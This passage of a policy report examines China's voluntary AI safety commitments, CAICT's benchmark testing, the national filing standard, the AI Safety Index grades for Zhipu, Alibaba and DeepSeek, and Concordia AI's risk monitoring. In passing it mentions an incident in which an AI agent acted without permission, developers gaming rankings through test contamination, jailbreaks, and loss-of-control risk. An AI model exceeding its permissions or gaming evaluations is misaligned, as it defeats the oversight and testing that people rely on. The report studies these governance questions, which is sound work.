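The hallucination tests are narrower than the 2024 questions but closer to what the companies promised, since Commitment II stresses reliability in fields where invented facts can do real damage. The sector scenarios in version 2.0 also fit Commitment II, and both cover finance. Data-security questions could show whether a model leaks private information, which Commitment III forbids. But prompts cannot establish whether a company has a safety team with a named leader or an incident plan for its servers.

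CAICT is leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risks, with specific requirements for organisation, procedures and risk control. Assessors could eventually use it to check much of Commitment I. A separate standard on how to run safety benchmarks for large models was still only a proposal in CAICT's industry report. It could make results from different testers easier to compare, but assessors couldn't use it to judge compliance unless someone also set a pass mark and tied it to the pledge.

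### CAICT as convener and tester

CAICT both convenes the companies and tests their models, which gives it a conflict of interest. It needs companies to keep signing pledges and registering for tests, so it has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. It also has an interest in showing that its scheme works.

Anonymous results are the most visible sign of this problem, though companies might not take part without anonymity. The results show the industry where models are weak, but customers can't use them to avoid a bad model, and a company with a poor score faces little public pressure to improve. Certificates could make public information more one-sided, because a company that does well can advertise its certificate, while one that does badly can stay silent unless CAICT publishes its name.

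Companies also help to build the benchmark. If model developers are among the 30 or so partners, they may know more about the questions than an independent tester would want them to. In its industry report, CAICT says that some developers cheat on model rankings and that methods for detecting test questions in training data are still immature. It adds that most testing still resembles an exam, and that research on testing models in changing, realistic conditions has only just begun. Those remarks are about tests of ability, but safety tests built from fixed prompts have the same weakness.

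Another limit is that the coding models were already public when CAICT tested them. In the United States, CAICT's governance report notes, the evaluator METR has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on testing before deployment. A similar arrangement in China would bring CAICT's work much closer to Commitment II.

There is still a good case for having CAICT run the tests. It has done third-party AI evaluations since 2018 and runs a ministry laboratory that specialises in them. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes it as a promising partner for foreign safety institutes to work with on evaluations, and says its leadership of AIIA probably gives it a lot of influence over Chinese industry. An academic laboratory would be more independent, but might struggle to get a telecoms company or a phone maker to hand over a product for testing.

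When Ding checked in mid-2025, CAICT was also publishing new results every quarter. SuperCLUE-Safety, another Chinese safety benchmark, had not added new models since January 2024, and Flames, a test of models' values by Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University, had not been updated since December 2023. Regular testing is especially important in this field because the score of last year's model is a poor guide to how this year's will perform.

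In March 2026, CAICT's Wei Kai became a vice-chair of the new AI safety working group at TC260, China's main standards body for AI safety, so lessons from the benchmark could inform rules that apply well beyond the signatories. The double role can also be useful when a problem spreads quickly. During the security scares over OpenClaw, AIIA focused on the cloud providers, collecting their best practices and running security tests.

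## What outside researchers have found

Researchers outside the alliance disagree about what the signatories meant by safety. In January 2025 Singer took the Commitments as a sign of "surprising consensus" between leading Chinese and American developers on the need for safeguards. His main evidence is that the Commitments resemble the Seoul commitments. He also argues that China tends to launch its own version of an international idea, phrased in Party language, shortly before joining the international one. In 2023, for example, it announced a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, a British-led statement on AI risk. Singer hoped that many more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments in Paris, but only MiniMax and 01.AI did.

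Singer says earlier AIIA pledges foreshadowed regulation. If the Commitments do too, what Chinese regulators mean by safety matters. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, replied to Singer in July 2025 that they primarily mean political control.

### The filing standard

Colville's main evidence is the national standard that supports filing, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It came out in April 2025, took effect that November, and lists 31 risks in five groups.

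| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion of state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy |
| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Badly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance |

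A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the rest. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The provider also needs 500 questions that the model must refuse and 500 that it must not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups and history. To pass, a chatbot must therefore give acceptable answers to some sensitive questions rather than refuse them all.

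None of the 31 entries mentions help with weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, though the broad entries on national security and illegal content might cover some misuse. Colville counted 10 of the 17 original signatories among the contributors to the standard, and its list of drafting organisations confirms his count. The list includes DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, but not Zhipu or Tencent.

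Colville also ran a small test, asking three chatbots in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 recommended none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes but added government-sponsored ones. On another question, GLM-4.5 denied that Taiwan had ever had a "democratization process".

Colville reports only one question that he put to all three models, with no repeat runs and no foreign model for comparison. He reached DeepSeek's model through another company's service, which suggests that its political answers come from its training and not just from a filter on DeepSeek's website. But the answers are weak evidence about what the Commitments mean, because a developer can train a chatbot to follow the official line on Xinjiang and also test whether it will help someone make nerve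 gas.

### Singer's and Colville's readings compared

The wording of the Commitments doesn't settle the argument. Commitment II's list of testing priorities includes neither political content nor weapons. The closest match to that list in the filing standard is the last group of risks, which covers bad answers in medicine and finance. The version of Commitment VI that the companies signed in 2024 did mention "uncontrollable elements", which slightly supports Singer's position.

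The two texts also overlap on more routine matters. The standard requires providers to audit their code for vulnerabilities, reassess a model after an important update and tell users about a service's limitations. A company that followed the standard would already be keeping parts of Commitments II, IV and V.

Colville is right about what a company must do to launch a chatbot in China, but his inference from those requirements to the Commitments is weaker. The internet regulator runs the filing process, whereas the Commitments came from AIIA and CAICT, which are linked to the industry ministry. CAICT also referred signatories to OpenAI's and Anthropic's risk frameworks, which it is unlikely to have done if it had only political content in mind.

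Several official or state-backed texts also use "safety" in the wider sense:

- CnAISDA's founding document of February 2025 called for early-warning thresholds for AI that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks", according to Elmgren, Singer and Guest in AI Frontiers.
- A voluntary national standard on risk management lists weapons-related misuse and loss of control among its sources of risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a rating of AI companies by an American nonprofit.
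- The World Internet Conference, which has close ties to the internet regulator, proposed joint restrictions on the use of AI in fields related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as AI Safety in China reported.
- In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" (失控) at the World AI Conference. It was his first known mention of the risk in connection with AI specifically, according to Rebecca Arcesati, a China analyst writing in DigiChina's *Forum*.
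- By September 2026 the internet regulator itself had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks, according to Concordia AI.

Arcesati doubts that these signals amount to agreement with foreign researchers. "Control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about models with goals of their own.

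*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives two views of how far practice has changed. People close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin that safety in practice meant security and control of information. He found that laboratories mostly treated safety as a compliance obligation and mostly did not prioritize loss of control over AI. Paul Triolo, who also attended the conference, thought this older understanding of safety was beginning to change and called Xi's remarks groundbreaking.

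Graylin's evidence comes from private conversations, but it deserves more weight here than a speech because it concerns what companies and regulators do. Singer's reading fits official language much better now than when he wrote, but Colville's is still the better guide to what a company has to test before launching a product.

### Chinese companies and the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments are a harder test of Singer's hopes, because their deadline for publishing a safety framework passed in February 2025. In October 2025 Singer, writing with Elmgren and Guest, concluded that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments and that compliance was also patchy among signatories from other countries.

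A month later, the Future of Life Institute appeared to contradict them. Its November 2025 indicator on the Seoul commitments lists Zhipu, under its international name Z.ai, as having published a framework, with "implementation in progress". It lists DeepSeek and Alibaba as non-signatories.

The two statements appear compatible. Elmgren, Singer and Guest were judging whether companies had done everything they promised, and a framework still being put into practice would not meet that standard. Zhipu could also have published something in the weeks between.

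Later evidence, though, suggests that the institute's entry was wrong. In December, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) urged Zhipu to publicise its full framework. The July 2026 edition lists the framework as unpublished, and Zhipu gave the same answer in the institute's survey for that edition. The November wording closely matches one of the survey's multiple-choice options, so the institute may have copied the answer Zhipu selected in 2025. It seems unlikely that Zhipu published a framework and then withdrew it.

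Zhipu was therefore almost 16 months late when the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Zhipu also told the institute that it had commissioned no outside safety tests before the release covered by the survey. This appears to be a second shortfall, because Seoul signatories promise both internal and external red-teaming. It doesn't breach Commitment II, which lets a company use its own specialists.

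The index does not cover MiniMax or 01.AI, and the October 2025 verdict is still the latest evidence on them. Outside China, the French company Mistral has also signed the Seoul commitments without publishing a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have published theirs, but the institute says all four have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

### How the AI Safety Index rates three signatories

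No outside group has audited the Commitments. The AI Safety Index comes closest, because it rates three of the signatories on some of the same subjects. For the latest edition (July 2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and the companies' survey answers. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

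The table gives the December 2025 grade first and the July 2026 grade second.

| Area | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D, D- | D-, D- | D, F |
| Risk assessment | D+, F | D, F | D, F |
| Current harms | D, C- | D+, C- | D+, D- |
| Safety frameworks | D-, D- | F, D- | F, F |
| Existential safety | F, F | F, F | F, F |
| Governance and accountability | D, F | D+, D- | D, F |
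| Information sharing | C-, D | D+, D | C-, D- |

These are poor grades, although no company scored above C+ overall in either edition. The falls are harder to interpret. A drop from D to D- may mean very little, because the grades rest on judgement and two experts left the panel between editions while one joined. DeepSeek's grade fell further, but the institute assessed its V3.2 model because V4 came out after the cut-off for selecting companies.

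The grades for risk assessment are the most relevant to Commitment II. All three companies fell to F because they had published little about expert reviews, trials by outsiders or tests for dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. That is a particular problem with DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not answer the survey. A company that tested its models thoroughly but published nothing could keep Commitment II and still get an F.

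Other grades have less to do with the Commitments. "Governance and accountability" covers a company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers, which the pledge leaves out. "Information sharing" is closer to Commitment V, but it also depends on whether a company has answered the institute's own survey and signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed that statement. This gives Singer's argument some support, since at least one Chinese developer's leader has publicly endorsed a concern well outside the filing standard.

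The index quotes parts of the Commitments in its section on safety frameworks, "just for reference", because the three companies had no frameworks of their own to grade. One reviewer dismissed such pledges as "generic". The index identifies the July 2025 text as the one the companies, including DeepSeek, signed, but the known signatures are on the 2024 version.

Zhipu's survey answers are some of the most useful evidence about the Commitments. The company reported a Safety Center with more than ten technical staff, who work on preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), on safety classifiers and on other protections for its products. It also said it had every emergency measure on the institute's list, including a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, a live drill in the past year and a 24-hour duty roster. The institute could not verify these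 answers, but if they are accurate, Zhipu has gone a good way toward the safety teams in Commitment I and the incident plans in Commitment IV.

Reviewers also praised Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and for properly handling an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. This is relevant to Commitment V and to the original wording of Commitment VI, which covered agents.

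The institute's main criticism of all three companies was that their ratings owed more to Chinese regulation than to their own safety leadership. It described leaving the gravest risks entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". Graylin heard much the same in Shanghai. However, the institute stopped collecting evidence before Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights and before ByteDance set up its alignment team. The index also leaves out ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei.

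### Concordia AI's risk monitoring

Concordia AI directly tests models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, Concordia AI benchmarks what a model can do and how safely it behaves, then combines the results in a Risk Index. A capable model with weak safeguards gets a high index, while strong safeguards or limited capabilities lower it.

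*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that, over about a year to late 2025, the highest risk index any model had reached rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biological risks, 17% in chemical risks and 50% in loss of control. This is a running maximum, which never falls and which one risky model can raise, so the figures describe the riskiest models rather than typical ones.

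The trends for model families are more informative about the signatories. The cyber offence indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax spiked early and then declined, while those for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude stayed low. All three Chinese companies signed the Commitments in December 2024, but the pledge may not explain the decline, because they also had commercial and legal reasons to improve their safeguards. A model can also remain easy to misuse even as its index improves, and CAICT found many coding models easy to misuse.

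Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026, released on 29 May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control stagnated. The 2025 Framework also focuses more on misuse. The pledge is unlikely to explain the trend, because the platform also covers foreign developers who never signed it. Misuse is probably the easier problem, because a developer can train a model to refuse a request for a poison recipe much more easily than it can establish what an agent will do unsupervised.

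On 12 August Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, so changes to the tests or the scoring may account for part of the increase over the 2025 figures. The finding also covers the field as a whole, so it does not show that any particular signatory's models became more dangerous.

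More capable models could account for much of the rest. If a developer keeps its safeguards the same while its model gets much better at hacking, its Risk Index will go up.
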